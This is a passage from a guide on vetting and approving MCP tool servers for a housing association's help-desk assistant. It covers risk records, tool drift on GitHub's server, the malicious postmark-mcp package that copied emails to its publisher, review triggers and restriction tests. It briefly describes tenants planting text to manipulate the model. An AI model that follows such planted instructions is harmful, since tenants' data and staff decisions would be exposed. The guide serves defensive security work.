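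Without these limits, the association expects the assistant to save 60 hours of staff time a week. With them, staff must send 1,200 drafts by hand, which takes about 25 seconds each, or 8.3 hours in total. Looking up 200 tenant records takes another 3.3 hours, and the remaining limits add about 1.4 hours, so the restricted assistant still saves 47 hours a week.

The worst plausible misuse is now the stolen token. The thief would have to break into the server or find the token in a log, as the Mittwald attacker did with customers' session tokens, and could then read complaints, phone numbers and whatever else tenants had written in 300 tickets. An alert on any burst of more than 50 tickets in an hour would limit how long this could go on. The decision record might read:

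| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Connect with limits |
| What the approval covers | Version 2.4 of the server, its nine tools, this account and this host |
| Worst plausible misuse left | A thief uses the token to read about 300 open tickets |
| Other remaining risks | Staff send a false draft; a tenant's planted text marks their own repair as urgent |
| Usefulness lost | 13 of 60 hours a week |
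| Who accepts the risk | The director of housing |
| When the approval ends | After six months, or when any review trigger occurs |

The director of housing signs because they answer to tenants for a data leak and have the authority to refuse. The developer who built the server can explain the risk but shouldn't be the one to accept it.

The decision would be different if the help desk's supplier offered only one kind of account, with access to everything. The draft tool and the shorter tool list would still limit the model, but a stolen token would expose the tenants who had fled violence. Saving 47 hours a week would not justify that risk, and the association should refuse to connect the server. If the server offered only `search_handbook` and its account could read nothing else, the association could connect it as it is.

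### Why approval expires

An approval covers a server only as it was when it was reviewed. The official GitHub server shows how much can change without anyone acting in bad faith. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, from November 2025, counts more than 90 tools on it, including `delete_file` and one that deletes the logs of automated jobs. Sam Morrow of GitHub said in a talk at the 2026 AI Engineer conference that the number had peaked above 100.

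In October 2025, GitHub (2025) reduced the set of tools that are on by default and merged its pull-request tools into "fewer, more powerful tools". It later did the same for its project-planning tools. Fewer tools leave the model more room for the user's task, but a team that approves a merged tool by name knows less about what it has allowed. In the June documentation, for example, `discussion_comment_write` can add, edit or delete a comment depending on one input. A developer can add a deletion option to such a tool without changing its name. GitHub also keeps old names working when it renames a tool, so a team's list of allowed tools can keep working without anyone checking what the new version does.

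Hosts often pass such changes straight to the model. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, almost all hosts enable new tools automatically, so a server that gained a tool for deleting repositories would make it available to every connected agent without approval. The paper recommends using an allowlist to block unapproved tools and showing the user why a tool was blocked. Its authors work for companies that sell security and compliance products, including an MCP gateway, but a host or server with its own list of allowed tools can block the rest without a gateway.

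A hostile publisher can deliberately add malicious code in an update. In September 2025, someone published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It copied a genuine server from Postmark, an email delivery service, and worked normally for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher. Koi, the security company that discovered this, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

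The Hacker News (2025) reports that the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so all 15 clean versions came out within about two days. These dates don't support Koi's account that the tool became malicious after users had trusted it for a long time. The package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is based on a guess that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use.

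The case is useful for checking which precautions would have worked:

| Precaution | Would it have prevented the theft? |
|---|---|
| Asking Postmark whether the package was genuine | Yes. Postmark had not published its server on npm |
| Pinning the version | Only for people who installed a clean version in the first two days |
| Comparing the tool list with a saved copy | Probably not, because the change was in the code |
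| Blocking outbound traffic except to Postmark | No. The copies left through Postmark's own service |
| Sending a test email after each update and checking the recipients in Postmark's log | Yes, if the team did this before using the new version |

The publisher deleted the package after Koi contacted them, but copies on users' machines kept working. A team therefore needs its own way to switch a server off quickly. Revoking the server's credential at the back end works even if nobody knows how many machines have a copy.

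### Pinned versions, saved tool lists and review triggers

Pinning means naming one exact version in the launch command so the host doesn't fetch the latest one. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* recommends repeating the full vetting before each update. That is a lot of work for a small team, and a pinned version also misses security fixes, such as the one for the Python SDK's sign-in flaw. A reasonable compromise is to read the release notes promptly, install security fixes after a short test, and leave new features for the next review.

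A team can't pin the version of a server that a vendor hosts, but it can save the tool list it approved, including every name, description, input schema and annotation. A small program can then compare that list with the live one each day. This would detect a new tool or a rewritten description, but not a change in the code that runs the tools.

These events should reopen the decision:

| Trigger | How the team finds out | What to check again |
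|---|---|---|
| A new version | The publisher's release notes, or a request to change the pinned version | Code changes and a test run |
| A new or altered tool | The daily comparison | The action table and the misuse cases that use the tool |
| A new scope or a stronger account | The back end's administration page | The data inventory |
| A new owner or publisher | The package page, the contract or the news | Who runs the server and who can change it |
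| A new data source, or new people who can write into an old one | The administrator of the back end | Which data is both private and untrusted |

The last trigger is the most likely one for the help desk. If the association starts accepting repair requests through a public chat window, many more strangers can put text in front of the model, even though the server itself hasn't changed. A new host, a new model or another server in the same host should also prompt a review, since each can change which calls go through.

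Most reviews can be short. A corrected spelling in a tool's description takes a minute to review, and the person who maintains the threat model can record it without consulting the director. The director has to decide again if the worst plausible misuse changes or its impact goes up a band.

### Testing that a restriction still works

A setting can stay on the page after it has stopped working, for example because an administrator added the server's account to a group with wider access. The only way to know is to try the forbidden action. The association could run these tests on invented records:

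| Restriction | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The account can't delete tickets | Log in to the help desk with the server's credential and try to delete a test ticket | The help desk refuses |
| The account can't open the separate queue | Put a made-up word in a test ticket there and search for it with the credential | No result |
| The server returns only the open ticket | Call `read_ticket` with another ticket's number | The server refuses |
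| The removed tools are gone | Call `delete_ticket` by name | An error |
| Large reads raise an alert | Read 60 test tickets in ten minutes | The right person gets the alert |

The tester should call the tools directly instead of asking the assistant to misuse them. A model may refuse for reasons unrelated to the restriction, which would hide that the restriction no longer works. A separate test with the model shows whether it follows planted text, but that result changes with every new model, while a call blocked by a missing permission should fail every time.

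Each test also needs a comparison that succeeds. If an administrator's account can't delete the test ticket either, the refusal may come from a mistyped ticket number. The tests take perhaps an hour, so the association can run them after every trigger and every three months, and attach the results to the decision record.
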